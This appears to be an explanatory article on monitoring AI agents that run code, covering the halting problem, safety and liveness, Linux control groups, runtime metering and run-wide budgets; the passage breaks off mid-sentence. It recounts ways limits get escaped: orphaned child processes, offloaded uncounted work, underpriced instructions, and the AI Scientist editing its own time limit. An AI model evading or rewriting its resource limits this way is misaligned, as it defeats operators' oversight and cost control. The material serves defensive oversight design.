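# Monitoring AI agents that run arbitrary code under time and resource limits

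## Why can no overseer always tell whether an agent's program will stop?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next choice. Writing and running a program is one of the most useful actions and one of the hardest to supervise. Usually nobody reviews the program first, and it may contain any mistake a human programmer could make, including an infinite loop. The software that runs it therefore limits its time, memory and cost, and monitors the run. How much this software can find out about a program depends mostly on engineering, but computability theory sets limits that no engineering can remove.

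Suppose a user asks an agent for a number with a certain property. The agent writes a short script that tries candidates in turn, saves the first success to a file and exits. After sixty seconds, the script is still running and there is no file. It may find a number in a few seconds or in a week, or it may never find one because the test has a bug that rejects every number.

The agent has the user's request, the text of its script and any output the script returns, though there is none so far. The script has its own code and data. The oversight layer, the software that runs, meters, watches and stops the agent's programs, sits between the script and the machine. It starts the script in a sandbox, a confined environment that restricts what a program can read, change, contact and consume. It can read the script's text, measure how much processor time and memory the script uses, and end the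 process.

A monitor is the part of the oversight layer that observes a run as it happens and can allow, block or stop it. Hamlen's lecture slides on computer security, *Enforceability Theory*, show it as a gate between an untrusted program and the system's resources. Each security-relevant event, such as opening a file, passes through the gate, and the monitor halts the process if the event would break the policy. Additions, comparisons and loop iterations inside the program produce no such events, and Hamlen lists this poor view of internal actions among the design's weaknesses. In the example, after the program has searched for a minute, the monitor has recorded no events and can measure only the elapsed time.

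A better view would help in many cases, but even an overseer with the full text of the script, its input and as much time as it needs could not tell whether some programs will stop.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No algorithm solves it in every case. Strachey (1965) published a proof of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had once told him a proof, but he had forgotten the details.

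Suppose somebody has built a perfect checker that takes the text of any program and, after a finite time, correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever". They could then write a program P that runs the checker on P itself. P loops forever if the checker returns "stops" and exits if it returns "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about P either way. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so no perfect checker can exist.

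*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out a common version of the argument in which a program doesn't have to get hold of its own text. The program q takes any program p as input, uses the checker to find out whether p would halt when given p's own text, and then does the reverse. If q is given its own text as input, it halts exactly when it does not halt.

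Adding a special rule for P to the checker creates a new program, and the same method produces a new P on which that checker fails. The proof does not apply to a checker that may return "don't know". Practical tools use this option, which leaves some programs unjudged.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the term "halting problem" nor this argument, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no algorithm can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the term in print in 1958.

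An agent is unlikely to write a contrived program like P by accident, but ordinary code can be just as hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and acts only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. If the user in the example had asked for this number, the agent's script would be short, readable and free of bugs, yet a correct forecast of whether it stops would settle the conjecture. Running the script for a while would not help much, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

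### What a run can confirm

If the script exits after 73 seconds, the run has shown that it stops. But no run can show that the script will never stop. If it is still running after sixty seconds, or even after a year, this shows only that it has not stopped yet.

An overseer can always determine whether a program halts within a given number of steps. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2006) uses a standard function that takes a program, an input and a number t, runs the program for t steps and reports whether it has halted. This function always finishes. An overseer could use it to check whether the program *ever* halts by trying t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but if the program never halts, no result from the function will show this, and the search will continue forever.

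An overseer can sometimes catch an endless run by noticing that the program has returned to an earlier state, but an endless run need not repeat itself. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will at some point start searching for a pair that does not exist, and it will keep checking larger numbers without ever returning to an earlier state.

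A question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. A property is confirmable (also called "semi-decidable" or "recursively enumerable") if some algorithm eventually returns yes whenever the property holds and never returns yes when it doesn't. If the property doesn't hold, the algorithm may run forever. Pérez-Acle compares a confirmable property to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. Halting is confirmable because an overseer can run the program and wait for it to stop. The number of steps it took is then evidence that it halts, which anyone can check by running the program again for that many steps.

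A property is decidable exactly when both the property and its negation are confirmable. If an algorithm decides the property, its yes answers confirm the property and its no answers confirm the negation. Conversely, if one procedure confirms the property and another confirms the negation, we can decide the property by alternating between them, one step at a time, because exactly one of them will eventually return yes for any given program.

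The overseer has to alternate between the two procedures because running one to its end before starting the other might take forever. Dovetailing extends this method to any number of programs. Halting is confirmable but undecidable, so the equivalence implies that its negation, "this program never stops", is not confirmable. People can still prove that many particular programs run forever, and for a loop with no exit condition this is obvious. But no mechanical procedure finds a proof for every program that runs forever without also accepting some that stop.

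For some questions, an overseer can confirm neither a yes nor a no. One such question is whether a program will give an answer on every possible input. Even after a thousand good answers, the program may hang on the next input, and if it seems to hang, it may only be slow.

| Question about a program | Is "yes" confirmable? | Is "no" confirmable? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop within a fixed number of steps? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
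| Does it ever stop on this input? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it ever write outside its own folder? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it answer on every possible input? | No | No | No |

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on an agent's programs divide in a similar way. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of allowed runs. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

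A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation has occurred by some definite moment, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. Examples are "the script never writes outside its working folder" and "the script never opens a connection to a host that is not on the approved list".

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the script eventually exits" or "the agent's web server eventually answers each request". Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ belongs to P. A script could still exit at the next step no matter how long it has run, so no finite part of a run can show that the requirement has been violated.

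"The script exits within sixty seconds" is a safety property, unlike "the script eventually exits", because a run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, and a clock is enough to detect that. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter, since a script that would have exited after 61 seconds violates it but satisfies the original requirement.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the running example, the user wants the script to write a correct number and exit. The safety part is that the script never exits with a wrong or missing number, and the liveness part is that it exits. A script that searches forever satisfies the safety part, so an overseer who checks only that part will find nothing wrong.

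An overseer also cannot always establish in advance that a program obeys a safety property. If the last line of the script is changed to delete the user's files after a successful search, the script obeys the rule "never delete the user's files" exactly when the search never succeeds. Pérez-Acle uses this construction to prove that violations of such a rule can be confirmed but compliance cannot. A monitor that blocks the deletion when the script attempts it does not need to predict whether the attempt will happen, and the formal theory of what monitors can guarantee starts from this advantage.

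### Rice's theorem and its limits

The trick of putting a search before an action works for far more than deletions. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, is undecidable.

Suppose a company has a tool that can always tell whether a program computes the company's payroll correctly. Take any program M and build a combined program that runs M, discards the result, and then runs a correct payroll program. The combined program computes the payroll correctly exactly when M halts, because otherwise it never reaches the payroll step. The tool's verdict on the combined program would therefore reveal whether M halts. No algorithm can determine this for every M, so no such tool exists.

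The theorem applies to what a program computes, not to facts about its text, such as whether the script contains a call to a delete function. It also assumes a language in which programs can run forever. Matos notes that it fails for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute if the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop begins. All such programs stop, so you can find out whether one returns 0 on the input 5 by running it, but whether it returns 0 on *some* input is still undecidable.

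Rice's theorem and the halting problem concern a single method that must be right about every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software-verification competition, about a third of which can run forever on some input. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that may not. When its ten answers per program had to agree, it would have placed second under the competition's scoring, behind the best specialised tool.

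These figures are impressive, but they come with less evidence than an overseer might want. When a model judged that a program could run forever, it also had to describe the endless run in a form that an automatic validator could check. The validator accepted the description for only 41% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind. The task required no proof for the verdict "stops", which matters more to someone deciding whether to keep waiting. The models also did worse on longer programs. The benchmark is public, so some of its programs may have been in the training data.

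Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, like the benchmark, suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. This is reassuring about an agent's honest mistakes, but much less so about code written to defeat the checker.

### Why finite memory does not rescue the overseer

All of this assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so a program that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. A program still running after 2^m steps must have returned to an earlier state, so running it for that long is enough to tell whether it will ever stop.

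The number of states, 2^m, is very large even when the memory is small. With 64 bits of memory, enough for eight characters of text, a machine that executes a billion steps per second would need about 585 years to go through all the states. With one gigabyte, the number of states has roughly 2.6 billion digits. Many programs stop or repeat a state much sooner, but the method has to allow for those that don't.

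Even a cleverer method sometimes needs this much computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker which is always right about whether programs with m bits of memory ever perform a forbidden action must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. It must also use about as much memory as the programs it checks. If it used much less, a program could run a copy of the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicted, as P did.

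Scripts in real sandboxes can read the clock or receive data over a network. Their behavior then depends on more than their own memory, so returning to an earlier memory state no longer proves that they will loop. Finite memory can also make a program stop before it finishes its task. A script that searches ever larger numbers for one with a certain property will, in principle, run out of memory and crash if it never finds one. Correctly predicting that the script will stop therefore doesn't tell the user whether such a number exists.

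## How is untrusted code run under time and memory limits?

An oversight layer can limit the resources a script uses even if it cannot predict whether the script will stop. It gives the script a budget, a fixed allowance of a resource such as time or memory, and stops or suspends the run when the budget runs out. This requires metering, which means keeping a running count of what the script uses. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is well placed to keep this count because it allocates processor time and memory to programs. Some language runtimes, the software that executes programs written in a particular language, also keep their own count.

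### One call from start to finish

Suppose the agent submits its number search with limits of 60 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The language model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments, most often a shell command that starts the script. The agent's software then starts a new process inside the sandbox to run the command, according to *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

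The sandbox usually exists before the call. It is often a container, a set of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files, the network and other processes. Containers for coding agents are slow to start, so the agent keeps one for the whole task. In the runs Zheng and colleagues measured, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time.

The oversight layer can create a control group for the call, a Linux mechanism that counts and limits the resources a set of processes uses. It creates a directory in a special file system, writes the limits into files in that directory, and then starts the script inside the group. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, a new process starts in the group of the process that started it. If the oversight layer instead moves a process that is already running, that process's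 existing children stay in the old group, and the memory it has already used still counts toward that group.

While the script runs, the kernel updates its counters, and the oversight layer reads them periodically and keeps its own timer. The search is still running after sixty seconds, so it has timed out. The oversight layer has the kernel kill every process in the group and waits for notification that none is still alive. It then returns whatever the script printed, along with the reason for the stop. Without the reason, the agent would see only empty output and could easily conclude that the search had finished and found nothing.

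### What each limit counts

One call can need several limits, because each catches a different kind of runaway program. The example in c-research's *Resource Limits*, the documentation of a small tool runner, allows a script 30 seconds of elapsed time, 10 seconds of processor time, 256 MB of memory, files of up to 50 MB and 64 open files.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
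| Wall-clock time | Seconds since the start, including waiting | The oversight layer kills the run |
| Total processor time | Seconds of execution, added up over all processors | The kernel or the oversight layer kills the run |
| Processor rate | Execution time within each short period | The program pauses until the next period |
| Memory | Program data, cached file contents, some kernel data | The kernel slows the program down or kills it |
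| Number of processes | Live processes in the group | The next attempt to start one fails |
| Disk rate | Bytes or operations per second | Reads and writes slow down |
| Disk space | Bytes stored | Further writes fail |
| Network | Destinations, connections or bytes | The sandbox refuses or delays the traffic |

Wall-clock time and processor time can differ widely. A script that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time, so only a wall-clock limit will end it promptly. A script that keeps eight processors busy uses sixty seconds of processor time in 7.5 seconds of wall-clock time. On a crowded machine, wall-clock time also passes while the script waits for a processor, so the same script with the same input may finish within its limit on one run and exceed it on another.

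A limit on the processor *rate* can slow a program but never stops it. Linux sets this limit as an allowance per period, both in microseconds, so an allowance of 50,000 in every 100,000 gives a control group half of one processor. The number search would run forever at half speed under this limit. A limit on *total* processor time does stop it, but the traditional Unix version applies to each process separately, so a script that keeps starting new processes can use far more than the limit overall. A control group's counter adds up the processor time of all processes in the group and its subgroups, and the oversight layer can kill the group when the total gets too high.

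The memory count includes more than the program's own data. Heo lists the page cache (file contents that the kernel keeps in memory), several kernel data structures and network buffers. A script that only reads large files can therefore raise the count. He describes the tracking as "not completely water-tight", though it covers all major uses.

The limit on the number of processes guards against a program that starts copies of itself until the machine can't start anything else. Capping the size of each file doesn't limit total disk use, because a script can write a thousand files just under the cap, so the whole file system the sandbox can write to needs a limit too. For network traffic, the destination often matters more than the volume. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called IronClaw whose sandboxed tools can only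 contact addresses on an approved list.

### Linux control groups

Control groups form a tree, so an operator can put an agent's whole task in one group and each tool call in a child group. The task's limits then apply to all its calls combined, and nothing inside the subtree can override them. The calls' limits may add up to more than the task's limit, since the calls are unlikely to peak at the same time.

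Memory has two limits. If the group exceeds the soft limit, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the processes down and tries to reclaim memory, for instance by dropping cached file contents or moving data to disk, but it doesn't kill anything. If the group reaches the hard limit, `memory.max`, and the kernel cannot reclaim enough, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group. An optional setting makes it kill the whole group at once, which avoids partial failures such as a test runner waiting forever for a worker process that was killed.

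With a soft threshold of 400 MB and a hard limit of 512 MB, a script whose memory use grows gradually would slow down after passing 400 MB and be killed at 512 MB. In between, the oversight layer could free memory elsewhere, raise the limit or stop the script in a more orderly way. A script that tries to allocate several gigabytes at once would leave the oversight layer almost no time to act.

Freezing stops every process in a group until someone unfreezes it. The frozen processes use no processor time but keep their state and memory. A wall-clock timer keeps running during the freeze unless the oversight layer pauses it too, so a program could miss its deadline only because its overseer froze it.

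An overseer that lists a group's processes and kills them one by one can miss new ones that the program starts in the meantime. The kernel's kill command for groups covers the whole subtree, including processes that start while it runs, and prevents processes from escaping to another group. A program that resists being stopped would require this command, though the number search wouldn't.

### What agents' programs consume

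An operator must choose the numbers to write into these files. Zheng and colleagues studied coding agents' processor and memory use without limits. They ran the agent Claude Code on 111 software-repair tasks from a public benchmark with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They recorded resource use every second, along with the start and end of each tool call.

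The agents used little processor time, on average 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory was the scarcer resource. The agent's own software used about 185 MB throughout, and running tests or installing packages temporarily raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. The bursts typically lasted one or two seconds, so measuring once a second may well have missed some of the highest peaks.

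With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB. Bursts were much less concentrated in tool calls with GLM, where the calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts. Memory use depended more on what the command did than on which tool ran it. Git commands added an average of 13.5 MB, while with Haiku, one test run in twenty added more than 518 MB.

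This makes it hard to set a single memory limit for the whole container. If the operator sets it at the peak, over 90% of the memory may be idle most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel will kill the container's processes during ordinary test runs, and the agent may lose minutes of work. Past runs are also a poor guide to future ones. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Three runs of one task are too few to establish how much repeated runs usually vary, but a forecast based on past runs has to allow for at least this much variation.

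AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues built in response, gives each shell command its own control group inside the agent's group. A wrapper around the shell creates the group, records the command's peak memory and duration, and removes the group when the command exits. Before a call, the agent can indicate whether it expects to need much memory, and the wrapper adjusts the soft threshold to match. When memory runs short, the system slows low-priority calls and then freezes them. These controls run inside the kernel as eBPF programs, small extensions that the kernel checks before loading, because a controller outside the kernel takes tens of milliseconds to react. If a call is terminated anyway, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output with the peak memory and a suggestion to try something smaller.

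In a modest test of the prototype, Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded memory traces at fifty times their original speed, with 1,100 MB of memory for a combined peak demand of about 1,233 MB. Without any isolation, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds, down from 71. Enforcement added 0.3% to the median request. These results show that brief delays can prevent a kill when the memory shortage is small and short-lived. No live agent took part, so the tests did not show whether one would declare its needs accurately or make good use of the message.

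### When slowing a program down changes its result

Slowing a program down is harmless if only its output matters, but it gives wrong results when an agent has written the program to measure speed. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a sandbox faithful if a tool call takes about as long and returns the same result as it would on a machine with all its promised resources free. A call counts as faithful if it takes less than 10% longer than the slowest of five reference runs on such a machine, and calls that take under a second are left out.

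The simplest way to get faithful runs is to reserve each sandbox's full allowance for the whole task. This is expensive because the sandbox sits idle whenever the agent waits for its language model. In one of Li and colleagues' workloads, the machine's processor use averaged only 23% over six hours under strict reservation. Sandboxes can also account for much of the total cost. On one benchmark, processors and memory made up 16.4% of it with the model GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

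TideSand places more sandboxes on a machine than the machine could serve at full load, and controls when their tool calls start. All traffic between the agent and its model passes through a proxy. When the model's response contains a demanding tool call, the proxy holds the response until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, this delay looks like a slow model. Because the wait happens before the tool call starts, it doesn't distort anything the call measures or count against a timeout that starts with the process.

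The scheduler has to guess how many processor cores the call will need. It takes the highest peak of the sandbox's last three demanding calls. If this is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the full limit, and otherwise roughly the peak itself. It then releases the call if

U + P + r ≤ 0.7 × C,

where C is the number of cores, U is the number in use, r is the new reservation, and P is the part of the reservations from the last ten seconds that does not yet show up in U. Without P, several calls could start at once against the same free cores. With 56 cores the threshold is 39.2. If U is 30 and P is 3, a call that reserves two cores can start, and one that reserves eight has to wait. A similar rule covers memory traffic.

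To deal with memory shortages, TideSand also moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and brings it back before their next call. In case its guesses are wrong, it saves the state of a few sandboxes before calls that might overload the machine. If the machine does overload, it stops some of these calls, restores the saved states and reruns the calls later. It saved a state for at most 2.9% of calls and rolled back at most 0.44%, with a processor overhead below 2%. Restoring a sandbox's files and processes can't undo a request that the program has already sent to an outside server, so a repeated call may send it twice.

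Li and colleagues recorded agents on three benchmarks with two models, then replayed the recordings, reusing the model's responses but running the tool calls for real. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation. It also ran 7–44% more of them faithfully than simpler ways of sharing the machine did at a similar speed.

The effect was clearest on AlgoTune, a benchmark that rewards agents for making numerical programs faster. Li and colleagues scored identical final programs for 32 tasks under different sandbox policies. Simple sharing changed the reward by +77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. With TideSand, the average change was −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. A repeat under strict reservation gave +1% and 5%, so TideSand still added some noise. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so the standard deviations are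 more informative. They suggest that an agent under simple sharing could pick the wrong program because of load from other jobs on the machine.

A version of AgentCgroup in the same comparison kept only 52–84% of calls faithful. This is weak evidence against the original design, because the tested version could not create a separate group for each call, which is the core of that design. But throttling is bound to reduce fidelity somewhat, because it slows down calls that have already started.

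### Counting inside the language runtime

A language runtime can count the steps a program executes, which the kernel doesn't track. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to, and some of its runtimes can limit a program's steps with a budget called fuel. The runtime adds instructions to the program that subtract from a counter as it runs, typically one unit for each ordinary instruction, and stops the program when the counter runs out. This is a practical version of the halting test with a fixed number of steps. Given the same input and the same version of the runtime, the number search would stop at the same candidate every time, on a fast machine or a slow one. The counting adds work throughout the run, including on every pass through a loop.

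Ethereum needs this repeatability because thousands of computers on its network run the same program and have to agree on the result they record. They couldn't agree if a fast machine finished and a slow one timed out. Each instruction therefore has a fixed price in a unit called gas. An addition costs 3 gas, and storing a new value permanently costs thousands. The person who submits a transaction sets a maximum and pays for what the program uses. If the gas runs out, as it always does in an infinite loop, the network stops the program and undoes its changes but keeps the fee.

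Interrupting a program periodically takes less computation than counting every instruction it runs. In the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime, for example, the host can advance a shared counter at regular intervals, and the program compares it with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. But the program stops wherever it is when time runs out, so two runs can stop at different candidates.

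*Monty* is a Python interpreter with built-in limits, which the software company Pydantic wrote to run code from AI models. It executes the program one instruction at a time and can check the limits as it goes. According to Pydantic's user guide, *Resource Limits*, the host can limit memory, the execution time of each piece of code it submits, and the depth of nested function calls. If a program asks for a string of a trillion characters, Monty calculates the size and refuses before allocating anything. A program can't catch the error for exceeding its time or memory, so a loop can't use that to keep running.

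Monty checks the clock every 256 instructions, or every 64 items in many built-in operations that loop over data, according to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, a separate list of its limitations. The number search consists of short arithmetic steps, so Monty would stop it very soon after its deadline. Some operations never reach a check, though. A program could build a pair whose two halves are both the same smaller pair, and repeat this sixty times. The result uses very little memory because the halves are shared, but comparing two such structures can take about 2^60 steps, or roughly 36 years at a billion steps per second. None of the pairs has 64 items, so Monty won't check the clock until the comparison has finished.

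With Monty, the host runs the interpreter in a separate worker process and kills the worker if it doesn't respond by a deadline. Monty normally detects excess memory use at its next check and reports an error, but a sudden burst can cross a hard ceiling set above the memory limit, which ends the worker. Pydantic advises the host to discard the session after any time or memory error, since the interruption may have left its data inconsistent.

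| Method | What it counts | Does it stop at the same point every time? | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control groups | Processor time, memory, processes, disk traffic | No | Work that other groups or machines do for the program |
| WebAssembly fuel | Instructions | Yes, with the same runtime and input | Time inside functions that the host provides |
| Ethereum gas | Priced instructions | Yes | Real costs above the listed price |
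| Periodic interruption | Elapsed time | No | Long operations between two checks |
| Monty | Time, requested memory, call depth, calls to the host | No for time | Long built-in operations, work on the host |

Published overheads for these methods are hard to compare. Pydantic, the vendor of Monty, reports that a fresh Monty sandbox starts in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 16 for Wasmtime, 195 for a local Docker container and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. These figures measure start-up rather than the overhead of metering. Monty also used a pool of existing workers, while the others started from nothing.

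Methods inside a runtime also only cover programs that stay inside it. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code review a release of Monty and describes it as useful mainly for transforming data and calling a few trusted tools, with large parts of standard Python left out. That is enough for the number search but not for a coding agent, which spends most of its tool time on test suites and other ordinary command-line programs. The operating system has to limit those programs, and Pydantic recommends an operating-system limit around Monty as well.

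### Where the count goes wrong

A budget only bounds what the meter counts, and programs can do expensive things outside the count without any intent to cheat.

A common problem is a child process that outlives the script that started it. If the search script starts a copy of itself in the background and exits, an overseer that watches only the original process will report that the call has finished, while the copy keeps searching. If the script runs in a control group, the copy stays in that group. The kernel continues to report that the group has live processes and refuses to remove it until they are gone, so the overseer can kill whatever is still running. Sometimes the agent needs a process to outlive the call, such as a web server that it will test in the next step. The overseer can put the server in its own group below the task's group, where its resource use still counts toward the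 task's budget.

Local meters don't count work done on other machines. A script that sends a job to a cloud service and waits for the answer looks idle. The same can happen on a single machine if the script asks a database server in another group to do the work. Monty's execution clock deliberately stops whenever the program waits for the host. A program could make a thousand calls to a host function that takes a minute each, nearly seventeen hours in total, and use almost none of its time limit. Monty therefore also limits the number of calls, to 1,000 per session unless the host chooses another number. It doesn't limit a session's total execution time, so the host has to add this up. The more general remedy is to meter such work where it happens, with a quota at the remote service or a charge for each call, just as limits on tokens and money meter an agent's use of the model.

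Counting instructions creates a different problem, because someone has to decide how much each instruction counts toward the limit. In September and October 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network with transactions that repeated an instruction for looking up the size of another program's code. The instruction used only 20 gas, but it could force every machine to read from disk, and a single block of transactions could contain tens of thousands of such reads. The transactions stayed within their gas limits because 20 gas was too little for the work involved. That October, Ethereum's developers raised the amount to 700 gas and adjusted the amounts for several other instructions that read stored data. Measuring time doesn't require setting these amounts, but it lacks the repeatability that Ethereum needs. Other systems limit the slow operation directly. Monty, for instance, refuses to convert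 a string of more than 4,300 decimal digits into a number, because the work can grow with the square of the length.

The last error is to store the limit where the program can change it. In 2024 the AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments on its own, tried to extend a time limit by editing its code instead of making the experiment faster. Control groups prevent this if the operator sets them up properly. A group's limit files belong to the level above, and even a program allowed to organize its own subgroups can't write to them. Pydantic's Monty server similarly lowers any limit above its own maximum. When Monty measures processor time, the host reads the kernel's counter for the worker process instead of relying on the worker's own figure.

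Some agents lack this separation. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents in 2026 and found that all four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who gains control of that code may be able to bypass the rules. A time limit in a settings file that the agent's own tools can write to is no safer than the one in the 2024 experiment, so the limit needs to be in a process or a group that those tools cannot reach.

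## How can a budget make a whole agent run finite?

Limits on each call do not limit how many calls an agent makes. When the number search times out after sixty seconds, the agent can submit it again with a higher starting number, and keep doing so after every timeout. It could also keep retrying a download from a server that no longer exists, or hand the task to a second agent that hands it back. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no stop conditions, budget or live cost monitoring, and the team found out only when it received a bill for $47,000.

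To limit the whole run, the oversight layer has to count something that every action uses up. The usual choices are money, turns of the agent's loop, and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and that providers charge for).

### The counting argument

Let B be the budget for the whole run, and let a step be one turn of the agent's loop, including the model call and the action that follows. The argument needs three assumptions: every step costs at least some fixed amount c greater than zero, nothing ever adds to the budget, and the oversight layer starts a step only if the remaining budget covers its cost. After n steps, the agent has spent at least n × c. It cannot have spent more than B, so

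n × c ≤ B, and therefore n ≤ B/c.

With a budget of 20 dollars and a minimum charge of 1 cent per step, the agent can take at most 2,000 steps. If its steps cost 5 cents on average, it will stop after about 400.

As with a single script, the oversight layer can enforce this limit without predicting whether the agent would ever stop by itself.

The preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves a more general version that covers budgets with several resources, provided that a single number calculated from all of them, such as a weighted sum, falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. The fixed minimum matters even with one resource. If the first step cost 10 dollars and each later step cost half as much as the one before, the agent could take infinitely many steps without using up a 20-dollar budget. This can't happen with a budget counted in whole tokens, because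 no step can use a fraction of a token.

The argument also doesn't cover how long a step lasts. A single step that hangs would keep the run from ending, even with 1,999 steps unused, so each step needs a deadline that includes its model call. If no step can last longer than sixty seconds, 2,000 steps take at most 33 hours and 20 minutes.

### Free steps, refills and uncounted helpers

Some steps may use none of the budget. If an operator runs the language model on its own hardware and counts only payments to outside companies, an agent that reads and rewrites the same local file can continue forever. Banu's theorem explicitly excludes cycles of free steps and endless idling. The simplest remedy is to count turns as well as money. With a limit of 500 turns, B is 500 and c is 1, whatever the turns cost. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them offer an iteration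 limit and a timeout.

A budget that keeps refilling does not make the whole run finite. An allowance of 20 dollars a day limits each day's work, but the run can continue indefinitely. A counter kept only in memory has the same flaw, because a crash resets it to zero. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe agent software that limits how often a failed workflow can go back and redo earlier work. The software reads the number of repeats so far from a permanent log. When they removed this safeguard to check whether their tests would detect its absence, the test run never ended.

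An agent can also start child agents that the budget does not cover. If each new agent receives its own 20 dollars and may start more agents, every agent can stay within its limit while their total spending grows without end. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that child agents can outlive their parent, so stopping the original agent may not help. The counting argument works again if every child's budget comes out of its parent's and starting a child counts as a step, because the limit of 2,000 steps then applies to all the agents together.

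### Reserving the cost of a call

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the oversight layer usually can't measure a model call's cost until the call has finished. A simple system therefore only checks that some budget remains before it starts the next call. The run still ends, since 2,000 steps at 1 cent or more each use up 20 dollars. But the last call can exceed the budget by almost the full cost of that call. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. When several calls run at once, each can start against the same remaining balance, and their overshoots add up.

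To prevent this, the oversight layer can reserve the worst-case cost of each call in advance. If S is the amount already spent, H the amount on hold for calls in progress and w the most that the new call can cost, it starts the call only if

S + H + w ≤ B.

When a call returns, the oversight layer releases its hold and records the actual charge. Say the agent has spent 19.40 dollars and the layer is holding 30 cents for a call in progress. A new call that could cost 35 cents has to wait, because the total could reach 20.05 dollars, which is over budget. If the earlier call turns out to cost 8 cents, the new total is at most 19.83 dollars and the new call can start.

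For a model call, the oversight layer can calculate w from the input length, which it knows, and a cap on the output length, each multiplied by its price. Ye and Tan mention such a cap but still classify cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable. For other paid services, the oversight layer needs a fixed price or a maximum charge that the service will honor.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same bookkeeping to an agent that books a trip. The agent's 2,000-euro budget covers everything it has committed to pay, including fees and amounts not yet charged. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract whatever the outside service returns. A small program checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. After committing 900 euros to one hotel, the agent can commit at most 1,100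 more, in any amounts and any order. The guarantee depends on an accurate description of each tool. If a hotel can charge more than its description allows, the agent can exceed its budget even if every proof is correct.

Reserving the maximum cost of each call can leave part of the budget unspent. An agent whose calls typically cost 5 cents but could cost 50 has to stop once it has less than 50 cents left. A lower cap on output leaves less of the budget unused, but it may cut off a useful answer.

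### Dividing a budget among agents

In Ye and Tan's framework, each agent works under a contract with seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools and skills it may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the success criteria and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits set a separate budget for each resource, for instance 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5. The contract ends when any one of these budgets runs out.

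Utilization shows how close the agent is to its nearest limit. If the agent has used an amount cᵢ of resource i, whose budget is bᵢ, then

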